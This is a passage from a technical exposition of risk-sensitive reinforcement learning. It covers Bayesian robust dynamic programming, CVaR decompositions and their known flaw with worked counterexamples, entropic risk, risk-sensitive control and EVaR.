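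The designer can widen the set by allowing larger variations. In tests on the two running tasks, variations that averaged up to 20 per cent made the policies safer but reduced their task performance. The right size depends on how much deployment might differ from training, which RAMU cannot estimate from data.

### Robust Bayesian dynamic programming

Han, He and Liu (2026), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed distribution over models with one that the agent updates as it learns. They also use two risk measures at every step. An inner measure $\rho_{\text{in}}$ acts on outcome randomness within each model, and an outer measure $\rho_{\text{out}}$ acts on model uncertainty:

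$$V(s) = \min_a \ \rho_{\text{out},\, p \sim \chi} \Big( \rho_{\text{in},\, s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)} \big( c(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \big) \Big).$$

Here $c$ is the ordinary cost of the task, and $\chi$ is the posterior over transition models given the data so far. RAMU's recursion has the same form, with the mean as the inner measure, but its $\mu$ stays fixed.

Han and colleagues illustrate the two measures with a policymaker who wants to raise the average income of the poorest 5 per cent but does not know the income distribution. Applying CVaR at 0.05 within each candidate distribution and CVaR at 0.5 across candidates protects the poorest 5 per cent in the worse half of the candidates. Pooling the candidates first gives the average income of the poorest 5 per cent of the pooled population, and those people may come mostly from one or two pessimistic candidates.

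If both measures are coherent, the dual representation applies twice and the result is again a worst case over transition models. With CVaR at levels $\alpha_{\text{in}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{out}}$, the worst-case model can make a next state at most $1/(\alpha_{\text{in}}\alpha_{\text{out}})$ times as probable as it is under the posterior's mean model. At levels of 0.5 and 0.6, the limit is about 3.3.

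The algorithm works in stages:

1. Run the current policy for a number of steps, with a small share of random actions so that the agent keeps exploring.
2. Update the posterior with the observed transitions.
3. Draw transition models from the posterior and compute the inner risk in each of them, then the outer risk across them. For CVaR, both calculations amount to sorting.
4. Repeat the Bellman update until the values hardly change, and choose the best action in each state.

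The formula uses a new draw from $\chi$ at every step, so it has the same problem as RAMU when the model stays fixed. If both risk measures are the mean, the state that the robot might not leave gets a value of 1.82 instead of 5.5. But learning limits the error, because a single step in that state reveals whether $q$ is 0 or 1, and the next posterior update corrects the value.

The protection also disappears as the agent learns. Han and colleagues prove that the posterior converges to the true model of the training environment if the agent keeps exploring and can reach every state. The outer risk measure then has no model uncertainty left to act on, and the values approach those of the best policy for the training environment. This is right if the agent is deployed in the same environment, but otherwise the guarantee can narrow to the wrong model, as with EPOpt's updates. Han and colleagues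 suggest stopping early or accepting a larger error to keep some robustness. RAMU's variations do not shrink with more data, so they are better suited to differences that training data cannot reveal.

The paper tests the algorithm on two small problems. In the first, the agent sees how many of ten coins landed heads and may bet that the next toss will have more heads or fewer. In training, each coin lands heads with probability 0.6. With the mean as the inner measure and the true training probabilities, the best policy bets on every count except 6. With CVaR at 0.2, it bets only when the count is at most one or at least eight. In the second problem, a shop decides how much stock to order. Switching the inner measure from the mean to CVaR at 0.2 makes the shop reorder when it has five units left instead of two, but the target stays at eight units.

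For the deployment tests, Han and colleagues trained for 2,000 steps in 20 stages, averaged the results over 50 runs and recorded the highest cost over a range of altered environments. In the coin game, they varied the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.7, then 0.4 to 0.8, then 0.3 to 0.9. In the stock problem, they shifted demand towards high or low values. In both problems, using CVaR at 0.6 as the outer measure gave a lower highest cost than using the mean, and the algorithm did better than ordinary Q-learning for most of training.

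They also compared the Bayesian method with two methods that minimise the worst expected cost over a fixed-size set of models around the training model. In the coin game, the Bayesian method did better when the change was small, and all methods performed similarly when it was large. The fixed-size methods had an advantage only late in training, and only when the size of their set roughly matched the actual change. Much of the Bayesian method's lead came early, when its posterior was still wide, so these results support it mainly for agents that must act with little data.

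In a test on market data, the more cautious version, which used CVaR as the outer measure, lost more than the version that used the mean. Both used the mean as the inner measure. The agent had sold a call option, which obliged it to pay out if a stock index ended above a set level, and it adjusted a protective holding of the index every month for about a year. On the Chinese CSI 300 index, it lost 401 yuan with CVaR and 96 with the mean. On the SSE 50 index, it lost 190 and 99. The standard Black–Scholes hedge lost 455 on the CSI 300 and 253 on the SSE 50. Each backtest follows just one price path, so it cannot show how the two versions compare in a bad market.

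## Conditional value-at-risk of the total cost

Designers who want to prevent disastrous runs usually care about a run's total cost, which nested risk and RAMU do not measure directly. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, 2015) applied CVaR once, to the total discounted cost in an MDP with a known nominal model. They claimed that this CVaR equals a worst-case expected cost under errors in the transition probabilities, and that their algorithm finds the policy with the lowest CVaR. The first claim is true after a small correction, but the second is false, and other researchers built on it for years before a counterexample appeared in 2023.

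### One budget for the whole run

Fix a policy, and let an adversary multiply the probability of each transition by a factor $\delta_t(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) \ge 0$. The new probabilities out of each state must still add up to 1, and for every run of $H$ steps the factors must satisfy

$$\delta_0(s_1 \mid s_0)\,\delta_1(s_2 \mid s_1)\cdots\delta_{H-1}(s_H \mid s_{H-1}) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Proposition 1 of Chow and colleagues equates the CVaR of the total cost $C$ at level $\alpha$ with the highest expected cost that this adversary can cause. The proof has to show that neither side can exceed the other:

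1. Under the altered model, the probability of each run is its nominal probability times the product of its factors. Call this product $Q$. The expected cost is then $E[QC]$.
2. $Q$ is never negative, averages 1 and is at most $1/\alpha$, so it belongs to the CVaR envelope. The adversary therefore cannot push the expected cost above the CVaR.
3. For the other direction, take the weight $Q$ in the envelope that attains the CVaR. Let $Q_t$ be the average of $Q$ over all continuations of the run after step $t$, so that $Q_0 = 1$ and $Q_H = Q$. Give the transition at step $t$ the factor $Q_{t+1}/Q_t$. These factors average 1 at every step, and their product along the run is $Q$.

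The factors in the third step depend on everything that has happened so far, but the proposition allows them to depend only on the time and the current state. Chow and colleagues overlook this difference in their proof, where they replace the products of factors with arbitrary weights on whole runs.

A two-step example shows that it matters. A robot passes through two doorways with a corridor between them. At each doorway it incurs a cost of 1 with probability 1/2 and no cost otherwise, and $\alpha = 0.75$. The worst three quarters of the runs are all those with at least one cost, so the CVaR is $(2 + 1 + 1)/3 = 4/3$. The adversary can reach this value as follows:

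| Cost at doorway 1, doorway 2 | Nominal probability | Factor at doorway 1 | Factor at doorway 2 | Product | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/4 | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/4 | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| 0, 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the first doorway had no cost, the adversary makes a cost certain at the second. Otherwise, it leaves the probability at 1/2. If the robot's state in the corridor does not include what happened at the first doorway, an adversary whose choices can depend only on the current state must use the same probability in both cases. Its best option is then a cost probability of 2/3 at one doorway and 1/2 at the other, which gives an expected cost of 7/6.

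Grand-Clément's statement of the result is correct because it lets the transition probabilities depend on the history. Adding the accumulated cost and the time to the state also works, because the adversary needs no other information about the past. The CVaR is an upper bound on the expected cost under every model within the budget, whether or not the transition probabilities depend on the history.

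### Which model errors fit the budget

At $\alpha = 0.1$ the adversary can make one transition ten times as probable, two transitions about 3.2 times as probable each, or ten transitions about 1.26 times as probable each. Chow and colleagues describe this as a budget for the number of things that can go wrong. It suits rare, isolated errors, such as a sensor misreading that was more likely than the designer thought, and hidden conditions drawn once at the start of the run.

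The budget describes persistent errors poorly. Suppose each of 100 steps fails independently with a nominal probability of 0.01. At $\alpha = 0.1$, no distribution in the set can make a run in which every step fails more than ten times as probable, so the highest constant failure rate in the set is about 0.0102. If a worn part doubles the rate to 0.02, the resulting distribution is far outside the set. The bound may still hold for a particular loss, but this is not guaranteed. For example, it does not hold if the loss is 1 when at least five steps fail and 0 otherwise, because the CVaR is 0.034 and the expected loss at the doubled rate is 0.051.

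Chow and colleagues call their set much less conservative than the rectangular set behind nested risk. This is true of many losses but not all, as the ten-step example showed.

The set of covered deployments also depends on the policy. Suppose a robot slips on an icy patch with probability 0.01 in the nominal model and 0.03 at deployment, and $\alpha = 0.1$. For a policy that crosses the patch twice, the probability of slipping both times rises by a factor of 9, which is within the limit of $1/\alpha = 10$. For a policy that crosses it three times, the probability of slipping every time rises by a factor of 27, which exceeds the limit. CVaR therefore bounds the expected cost at this deployment for the first policy but may not for the second.

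A single set can serve all policies if the budget applies to every sequence of states and actions, including those a given policy would never produce. For deterministic policies the equality still holds with this smaller set, because the adversary can leave all transitions unchanged after any action the policy would not take. Minimising CVaR over deterministic policies therefore minimises the worst case over a fixed set of environments. But this set excludes the icy patch for every policy if any policy could cross it three times, and transitions in its worst environments may depend on the robot's whole history. For a randomised policy, CVaR can exceed the worst case over this set, because reweighting runs can also bias the policy's random choices of action.

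### The level as an extra state

The adversary's constraint at one step depends on how much of the budget it has already used, so the set is not rectangular and the ordinary robust Bellman operator does not apply. Chow and colleagues started from a decomposition that Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler had proved for a fixed policy. Let $Z$ be the cost from the next step on, and let $y$ be the current level. Then

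$$\mathrm{CVaR}_y(Z \mid s) = \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{y\xi(s')}(Z \mid s'),$$

where each factor $\xi(s')$ lies between 0 and $1/y$ and the factors average 1. If the adversary uses a factor $\xi(s')$ on a transition, a budget of $1/(y\xi(s'))$ remains, which corresponds to CVaR at the level $y\xi(s')$.

In the doorway example, $y$ starts at 0.75. After a cost at the first doorway, the level is $0.75 \times 4/3 = 1$, and the expected second cost is 0.5. After a free first doorway, the level is $0.75 \times 2/3 = 0.5$, and the CVaR of the second cost is 1. The CVaR of the total cost is $\frac{2}{3}(1 + 0.5) + \frac{1}{3}(0 + 1) = \frac{4}{3}$, as before.

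To find a good policy, Chow and colleagues added a minimum over actions at every step:

$$V(s,y) = \min_a \Big[ c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{\xi} \sum_{s'} P_0(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s', y\xi(s')\big) \Big].$$

They proved that this operator is a contraction, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. They also claimed that $V(s,y)$ is the lowest CVaR at level $y$ that any policy can achieve from state $s$. If so, an agent would start at $y = \alpha$, take the minimising action, multiply $y$ by the worst-case factor for the transition it observed, and repeat. One computation would give the best policies for all levels and starting states.

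Since $y$ is continuous, the algorithm stores values at finitely many levels of $y$ and interpolates $yV(s,y)$ linearly between them. Because $yV(s,y)$ is concave in $y$, the adversary's problem stays easy to solve and the interpolation error is limited. According to the paper, the result approaches the optimum as the levels become denser.

Chow and colleagues tested the algorithm on a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. A vehicle moves one cell at a time, at a cost of 1 per move, but with probability 0.05 it moves to a random neighbouring cell instead of the chosen one. Hitting an obstacle costs 40 and ends the run. With 21 levels, the computation took about two hours. They then moved each obstacle to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5 and ran the original policies on 20 altered maps, 20 times each.

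| Training | Failed runs out of 400 | Mean cost of successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 1$ | More than 120 | 18.1 |
| $\alpha = 0.11$ | 5 | 18.9 |

The risk-averse policy failed far less often, with about 4 per cent more travel. The experiment measured the policies directly, so this result does not depend on whether the algorithm found the best policy. The result doesn't confirm the robustness guarantee, because the guarantee doesn't cover an obstacle moving into a free cell. On the original map, entering that cell never ends the run. Once the obstacle is there, entering it can end the run, and no budget covers a transition whose nominal probability is zero. The policy was probably robust because it kept further away from obstacles.

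### A promise of 100 that delivers 0

Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the algorithm can choose a bad policy no matter how finely it divides the levels. Their counterexample has a single decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, and $\alpha = 0.5$. In state 2 it always has a loss of $-200$, meaning a gain of 200. In state 1 it chooses between three actions:

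- Action 1 has a loss of 600 with probability 1/4 and $-600$ with probability 3/4. (These two values follow from the results that the paper reports.)
- Action 2 always has a loss of 0.
- Action 3 has a loss of 100 or $-400$ with equal probability.

Let $u$ be the probability the adversary assigns to state 1. It can be anything from 0 to 1, because $\alpha = 0.5$ allows the nominal probability of 1/2 to double. The decomposition then sets the level in state 1 to $0.5 \times u/0.5 = u$. For each action, the adversary's expected loss is $u$ times the action's CVaR at level $u$, plus $1-u$ times $-200$.

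| $u$ | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Lowest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | −150 | −125 | −150 |
| 0.5 | −100 | −100 | −50 | −100 |
| 1 | −300 | 0 | −150 | −300 |
| Highest over all $u$ | 0 | 0 | −50 | −100 |

The last entry in each action's column is its true CVaR, so action 3 is best, with a CVaR of $-50$. The algorithm instead takes the lowest value in each row and then lets the adversary choose the row. The result is $-100$, a predicted gain of 100, at $u = 0.5$. Actions 1 and 2 tie at that level, and the algorithm picks one of them, although both have a true CVaR of 0.

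The mistake is an exchange of a minimum and a maximum. If $\theta_\pi(u)$ is the expected loss of policy $\pi$ when the adversary chooses $u$, then in general

$$\min_\pi \max_u \theta_\pi(u) \ \ge\ \max_u \min_\pi \theta_\pi(u).$$

The left-hand side is the best achievable CVaR, which is $-50$ here, and the right-hand side is what the algorithm computes. Chow and colleagues treated the two as equal in the last step of their inductive proof of the optimality theorem.

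On the right-hand side, the agent chooses its action after seeing $u$, so it can use action 2 when the adversary makes state 1 unlikely and action 1 when the adversary makes it likely. But a real agent in state 1 sees only the state, not how likely an imagined adversary had made it. Policies in the "Lightning Does not Strike Twice" model need the same kind of information. Chow and colleagues cited that model's tractability as a reason to expect their own problem to be tractable.

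Hau and colleagues show that the loss from this mistake grows without bound as the stakes of action 1 increase, and that the mistake can occur at any $\alpha$ strictly between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 0.4$ in the same example, the computed value is $-75$, and actions 1 and 2 tie again. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of action 1 gets a CVaR of 50, although action 2 would have ruled out any positive loss.

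Several later methods relied on the faulty decomposition, and Hau and colleagues list the Bayes-adaptive planner of Rigter and colleagues as one of them. The error does not affect the planner's measured performance, but the decomposition cannot be used to prove that the planner finds optimal policies.

A similar decomposition for value-at-risk does find optimal policies. The level assignments and the policy are optimised in the same direction, so exchanging the order of the two optimisations doesn't change the result. The decomposition doesn't help a designer who wants protection against other distributions, because value-at-risk has no risk envelope.

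### The evaluation gap

The decomposition is correct for a fixed policy, but the algorithm still incorrectly evaluates the policy it returns. Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain this by examining policies whose actions depend on the level $y$. They define the evaluation gap as the difference between the value the recursion assigns to such a policy and the policy's CVaR in actual runs. When outcomes are measured as losses, the recursion's value is never above the true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look better than it is.

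The policy in the counterexample takes action 1 in state 1 if the level is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise. In the recursion, the worst-case $u$ is 0.5, so the agent arrives in state 1 with a level of 0.5 and always takes action 2. The true worst case for an agent that always takes action 2 is $u = 1$, with an expected loss of 0. But in the recursion, $u = 1$ raises the level to 1, and the policy switches to action 1. The recursion never evaluates action 2 together with $u = 1$, so it returns $-100$.

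Godbout and Durand prove that the gap is zero exactly when some worst-case weighting of whole runs has a consistent assignment of levels. The assignment has to meet three conditions:

1. It starts at $\alpha$ and ends, for each run, at $\alpha$ times the weight of that run.
2. The factors it implies average 1 at every step.
3. At each assigned level, the policy takes the action that it actually took in the run.

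The third condition has no effect if the policy ignores the level, so the decomposition evaluates every ordinary policy correctly. Some policies that use the level also have no gap between computed value and true CVaR. For example, one policy takes action 3 at levels of 0.5 and above and action 2 at lower levels. Its computed value and true CVaR are both $-50$, which is the optimum. The algorithm does not select it because the other policy has a lower computed value.

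Even a corrected algorithm could not produce one table of actions that is optimal for every initial $\alpha$. In the same example, action 2 is best for $\alpha$ below 0.375, action 3 from there to 0.6875, and action 1 above that. Godbout and Durand calculate that the best policies for $\alpha = 0.25$, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach state 1 at level 0.5, so the table would need three different actions for the same state and level. They recommend training a separate policy for each target level.

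The recursion still gives a lower bound on the best achievable CVaR, because exchanging the minimum and maximum cannot raise the value. A designer can estimate the returned policy's CVaR by simulation and compare it with this bound. If the two are close, the policy is nearly optimal. If they are far apart, as with $-100$ and 0, either the policy is poor or no policy can attain the bound. A deployment guarantee should use the simulated CVaR, with an allowance for sampling error.

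### Tracking the accumulated cost

Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott had published a sound method in 2011, four years before the faulty one. It adds the accumulated cost to the state instead of the level, and it starts from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula:

$$\min_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_b \Big\{ b + \frac{1}{\alpha} \min_\pi E[\max(C - b, 0)] \Big\}.$$

Both operations are minima, so their order makes no difference. For a fixed threshold $b$, the inner problem is an ordinary expected-cost problem in which only the cost above $b$ counts. One can solve it over a finite horizon as follows:

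1. Add a number $w$ to the state, which is the amount the agent can still spend before it reaches the threshold. It starts at $b$.
2. After a step with cost $c$, replace $w$ with $(w - c)/\gamma$. Dividing by $\gamma$ expresses the remaining amount in the units of the next step.
3. At the end of the run, charge $\max(-w, 0)$, the overshoot.
4. Work backwards with $U(s,w) = \min_a E\big[\gamma\,U(s', (w-c)/\gamma)\big]$.
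5. Choose the starting threshold $b$ that minimises $b + U(s_0, b)/\alpha$.

In the counterexample with $\alpha = 0.5$, the best threshold is $-200$. At this threshold, actions 1, 2 and 3 score 0, 0 and $-50$, so the method correctly selects action 3. At $\alpha = 0.25$ the best threshold is 0 and the method selects action 2, and at $\alpha = 0.75$ it is $-600$ and the method selects action 1. The three cases all had a level of 0.5, but they have different thresholds. The same table of $U$ therefore works for all three, and only the starting threshold changes. The agent can also observe the accumulated cost during a run, whereas it cannot observe the adversary's remaining budget.

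Tracking the accumulated cost is harder computationally because the cost can take any value in a range that depends on the problem and may be very wide, while the level always lies between 0 and 1. Godbout and Durand still see the level's fixed range as a practical advantage. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexample does not affect methods that track the accumulated cost.

The solution also shows how an agent with this objective behaves partway through a run when costs are never negative. Once the accumulated cost has passed the threshold, every further unit of cost counts equally, so the agent minimises its expected remaining cost and stops taking precautions against bad luck. If the accumulated cost is so low that it can no longer reach the threshold, the agent is indifferent between all its actions. The adversary's side of the calculation matches this. In the doorway example,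 the level rises to 1 after a cost at the first doorway, and the adversary leaves the second doorway unchanged. A designer who wants the agent to remain cautious after an accident needs a different objective.

### Uncertainty about the nominal model

The budget of $1/\alpha$ covers few persistent errors, so a designer may want to combine CVaR with a separate ambiguity set $\mathcal{M}$ of transition models. The objective is then the highest CVaR over the models in the set:

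$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{CVaR}^P_\alpha(C) = \sup_{P \in \mathcal{M}} \ \sup_{0 \le Q \le 1/\alpha,\ E_P[Q] = 1} E_P[QC].$$

The adversary first picks a model and then reweights the runs of that model. If $\mathcal{M}$ allows each transition to become up to $\kappa$ times as probable, the two steps together can make a run of $H$ steps up to $\kappa^H/\alpha$ times as probable. $\mathcal{M}$ describes how wrong the model might be, and $\alpha$ describes how much the designer cares about unlucky runs.

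Take the 100 steps with a nominal failure rate of 0.01 again, and count the failures.

| Failure rate allowed by $\mathcal{M}$ | Mean number of failures | CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.01 | 1 | 3.0 |
| Up to 0.02 | 2 | 4.7 |

The value of 4.7 bounds the average total cost over the worst tenth of runs, even if a worn part doubles the failure rate throughout. Neither static CVaR under the nominal model nor a worst-case mean would give this guarantee.

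The accumulated-cost method extends to this problem if $\mathcal{M}$ is rectangular and convex and nature may choose new transition probabilities at every step, depending on the history. For a fixed deterministic policy, the objective is then convex in the threshold $b$ and linear in the distribution over runs, and the possible distributions form a convex set. A minimax theorem therefore allows the designer to choose $b$ before nature chooses the model. The recursion gains a maximum over next-state probabilities:

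$$U(s,w) = \min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{sa}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\gamma\,U\Big(s', \frac{w-c}{\gamma}\Big).$$

If the true model is fixed throughout the run, the result is still an upper bound on its CVaR. The bound may be loose because it allows transitions to worsen depending on the accumulated cost, whereas the effect of a fixed fault such as a worn part doesn't depend on that cost.

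## Exponential utility and the relative-entropy penalty

With CVaR of the total cost, the adversary has one budget for the whole run. Entropic risk replaces this budget with a penalty. The adversary may choose any distribution over runs, but the penalty grows with that distribution's relative entropy from the nominal one. Control engineers used this objective long before anyone applied CVaR to reinforcement learning. In 1973 David Jacobson replaced the expected quadratic cost of a linear system with the expected exponential of that cost, and found that the best controller also solves a game against an adversarial disturbance. Peter Whittle developed the theory from the 1980s on.

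### A price for deviating

The entropic risk of a loss $X$ at risk aversion $\theta > 0$ is

$$\rho_\theta(X) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log E_P\big[e^{\theta X}\big].$$

It approaches the mean as $\theta$ goes to zero and the maximum loss as $\theta$ grows. The adversary's price depends on the relative entropy of its distribution $P'$ with respect to the nominal distribution $P$, also known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

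$$\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P) = E_{P'}\Big[\log\frac{P'}{P}\Big].$$

This is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if $P'$ gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under $P$.

The Donsker–Varadhan formula connects the two quantities:

$$\rho_\theta(X) = \sup_{P'}\Big\{E_{P'}[X] - \frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)\Big\}.$$

To derive it, multiply the nominal probability of each outcome by $e^{\theta X}$ and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Call the result $P^*$. Then $\log(P^*/P) = \theta X - \theta\rho_\theta(X)$. Splitting $\log(P'/P)$ into $\log(P'/P^*) + \log(P^*/P)$ and averaging under $P'$ gives

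$$E_{P'}[X] - \frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P) = \rho_\theta(X) - \frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P^*).$$

The last term is never negative and vanishes at $P' = P^*$, so $P^*$ is the adversary's best choice. Rearranging gives a bound for every deployment distribution:

$$E_{P'}[X] \le \rho_\theta(X) + \frac{1}{\theta}\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P).$$

Policy A from the five-model example has losses of 0, 2, 4, 8 and 14, and its entropic risk at $\theta = 0.2$ is about 8.3. The table compares the resulting bound with the one from CVaR at $\alpha = 0.4$.

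| Deployment probabilities of models 1 to 5 | Relative entropy | True expected loss | Entropic bound | CVaR bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 each | 0 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 11 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.14 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 11 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.92 | 11 | 12.8 | 11 |
| 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.97 | 12.4 | 13.1 | None |
| Model 5 for certain | 1.61 | 14 | 16.3 | None |

The CVaR bound stays at 11 until the deployment leaves the envelope, and then there is no bound. The entropic bound rises gradually with the distance from training. In the last row it is useless because it exceeds 14, the most policy A can lose. The inequality holds for every $\theta$, so a designer can evaluate a finished policy at several values of $\theta$ and use the lowest bound. A larger $\theta$ gives a bound that starts higher and rises more slowly.

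Like CVaR, exponential utility gives no useful bound for an outcome the designer never imagined or for a single robot whose mass comes from a continuous range, because the relative-entropy penalty is infinite in both cases. $\theta$ also depends on the units of the loss. Converting losses from dollars to cents multiplies them by 100, so $\theta$ has to be divided by 100 to keep the ranking of policies unchanged.

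### Normal and quadratic losses

If $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, multiplying its density by $e^{\theta x}$ gives another normal density with the same variance and mean $\mu + \theta\sigma^2$. The adversary therefore raises the mean by $\theta\sigma^2$. Half of that increase goes on the penalty, which leaves

$$\rho_\theta(X) = \mu + \frac{\theta\sigma^2}{2}.$$

With $\mu = 10$, $\sigma = 2$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the worst-case mean is 12 and the entropic risk is 11. If deployment raises the mean by $d$ and leaves the variance unchanged, the bound on the deployment mean is $11 + d^2/4$. The bound equals the true mean of 12 at $d = 2$, but it is 15 at $d = 4$, where the true mean is 14, and 36 at $d = 10$, where the true mean is 20.

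Quadratic losses behave very differently. Let $X = \frac{1}{2}Z^2$, where $Z$ is normal with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\rho_\theta(X) = -\frac{1}{2\theta}\log(1-\theta\sigma^2) \quad\text{if } \theta\sigma^2 < 1,$$

and the risk is infinite otherwise. The adversary raises the variance of $Z$ to $\sigma^2/(1-\theta\sigma^2)$. For $\sigma = 1$:

| $\theta$ | Worst-case variance | Entropic risk |
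|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.33 |
| 1 or more | Unbounded | Infinite |

When the adversary raises the variance to a large $s^2$, the expected loss is $s^2/2$ and the penalty is roughly $s^2/(2\theta\sigma^2)$. Once $\theta\sigma^2$ reaches 1, the expected loss minus the penalty grows without bound as $s$ increases, so the entropic risk is infinite. CVaR is finite for this loss at every positive $\alpha$, because its adversary cannot multiply the probability of an extreme outcome by more than $1/\alpha$. A lognormal loss has an even heavier tail, and its entropic risk is infinite at every positive $\theta$, so the objective cannot rank policies with such losses.

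### The breakdown point in control

The same thing happens in a controlled system, where the controller partly determines the variance. Suppose a state $x$ moves to $x + u + w$, where $u$ is the action and $w$ is a standard normal disturbance, and each step has a loss of $\frac{1}{2}(x^2 + u^2)$. Write the risk-adjusted future loss as $\frac{1}{2}px^2$ plus a constant. Taking the entropic risk over $w$ replaces $p$ with $p/(1-\theta p)$, which is finite only if $\theta p < 1$. Choosing the best action and repeating the calculation until $p$ settles gives

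$$p = 1 + \frac{p}{1+(1-\theta)p}, \qquad u = -(p-1)x.$$

At $\theta = 0$ this is ordinary linear-quadratic control, with $p \approx 1.62$. The controller reacts more strongly as $\theta$ rises. At $\theta = 0.5$ the solution is $p = 2$, so $\theta p = 1$ and the risk becomes infinite for every controller, which Whittle called "neurotic breakdown".

In 1988, Keith Glover and John Doyle connected risk-sensitive control to $H_\infty$ control, which limits the damage from the worst possible disturbance without assigning probabilities to disturbances. If the system starts at $x = 0$, the risk-sensitive controller keeps the total of $x^2 + u^2$ at or below $1/\theta$ times the total of $w^2$ for every sequence of disturbances.

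| $\theta$ | Action | Highest ratio | Guaranteed limit $1/\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $-0.62x$ | 3.62 | None |
| 0.25 | $-0.76x$ | 2.74 | 4 |
| 0.4 | $-0.88x$ | 2.28 | 2.5 |
| Approaching 0.5 | $-x$ | 2 | 2 |

No controller can push the ratio below 2 in this system, so breakdown occurs exactly where the designer asks for more robustness than is possible. A designer can therefore learn how much disturbance the system could ever tolerate by raising $\theta$ until the equations have no solution.

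The relative-entropy penalty also determines which errors the guarantee handles well. If the adversary shifts the mean of the disturbance by $h$ at one step, the penalty is $h^2/(2\theta)$. At $\theta = 0.4$, an unmodelled push of 0.1 at each of 100 steps therefore raises the bound on the total loss by only 1.25. A wrong coefficient in the dynamics acts like a push proportional to $x$, so its penalty depends on how large the controller lets the state become. In 2000, Ian Petersen, Matthew James and Paul Dupuis handled uncertain stochastic systems by limiting the relative entropy between the nominal and the actual noise. Their work also covered controllers that receive only noisy measurements.

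The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought these methods into macroeconomics and proposed choosing $\theta$ according to how easily a statistician could tell the worst-case model from the nominal one using the available data. For a normal loss, the worst case shifts the mean by $\theta\sigma$ standard deviations. With 100 observations and $\theta\sigma = 0.2$, the best test that treats the two models evenly picks the wrong one about 16 per cent of the time, so the worst case is worth taking seriously. With the same number of observations and $\theta\sigma = 1$, the test would almost never be wrong, and the designer would be guarding against a model that the data had already ruled out. This way of choosing $\theta$ only works if deployment resembles the period that produced the data.

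### Entropic value-at-risk

A designer who prefers a hard limit can fix the relative entropy itself. Entropic value-at-risk (EVaR) at level $\alpha$ is the highest expected loss over all distributions with relative entropy at most $\log(1/\alpha)$:

$$\mathrm{EVaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P)\le\log(1/\alpha)} E_{P'}[X] = \inf_{\theta>0}\Big\{\rho_\theta(X)+\frac{1}{\theta}\log\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big\}.$$

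The right-hand side is the entropic bound with the best $\theta$ for that limit on relative entropy. EVaR is a supremum over a fixed set of distributions, so it is coherent. Unlike the bound with a fixed $\theta$, it therefore scales in proportion to the loss when the units change.

EVaR is never below CVaR at the same $\alpha$. If no outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as probable as in training, then $\log(P'/P)$ is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$ everywhere, and so is its average. The EVaR set therefore contains the CVaR envelope. *RASR* (Hau and colleagues) describes EVaR as the tightest conservative approximation to CVaR and value-at-risk obtainable from the Chernoff inequality, a standard bound on tail probabilities.

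For policy A at $\alpha = 0.4$, CVaR is 11 and EVaR is about 12.5. Suppose the five models have probabilities 0.05, 0.05, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7 at deployment. Model 5 is then 3.5 times as common as in training, which puts this distribution outside the CVaR envelope, and the expected loss of 11.1 is just above the CVaR bound. EVaR covers this deployment because the relative entropy is 0.60, below the limit of 0.92. When deployment is certain to involve a single model, EVaR has no advantage over CVaR, because both include that distribution only if $\alpha$ is at most the model's nominal probability.

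### How the price splits across steps

The probability of a run is a product of transition probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. If the policy stays the same, the relative entropy of a whole run is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(P'\|P) = E_{P'}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(P'_t(\cdot\mid \text{history})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The adversary incurs a penalty for each deviation when it makes it, and its earlier deviations don't change that penalty. CVaR's limit on the product of the factors and EVaR's limit on total relative entropy do not separate in this way. In *Law Invariant Risk Measures and Information Divergences*, Lacker (2015) studied the general link between chain rules of this kind and weaker and stronger forms of consistency over time.

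On the risk side, the separation appears as the identity

$$\rho_\theta(X) = \rho_\theta\big(\rho_\theta(X\mid Y)\big),$$

which holds because the outer exponential cancels the inner logarithm. Static and nested entropic risk are therefore the same. In the earlier example with two fair coin flips, entropic risk at $\theta = 1$ is 1.24 either way, and it doesn't matter when the results become known.

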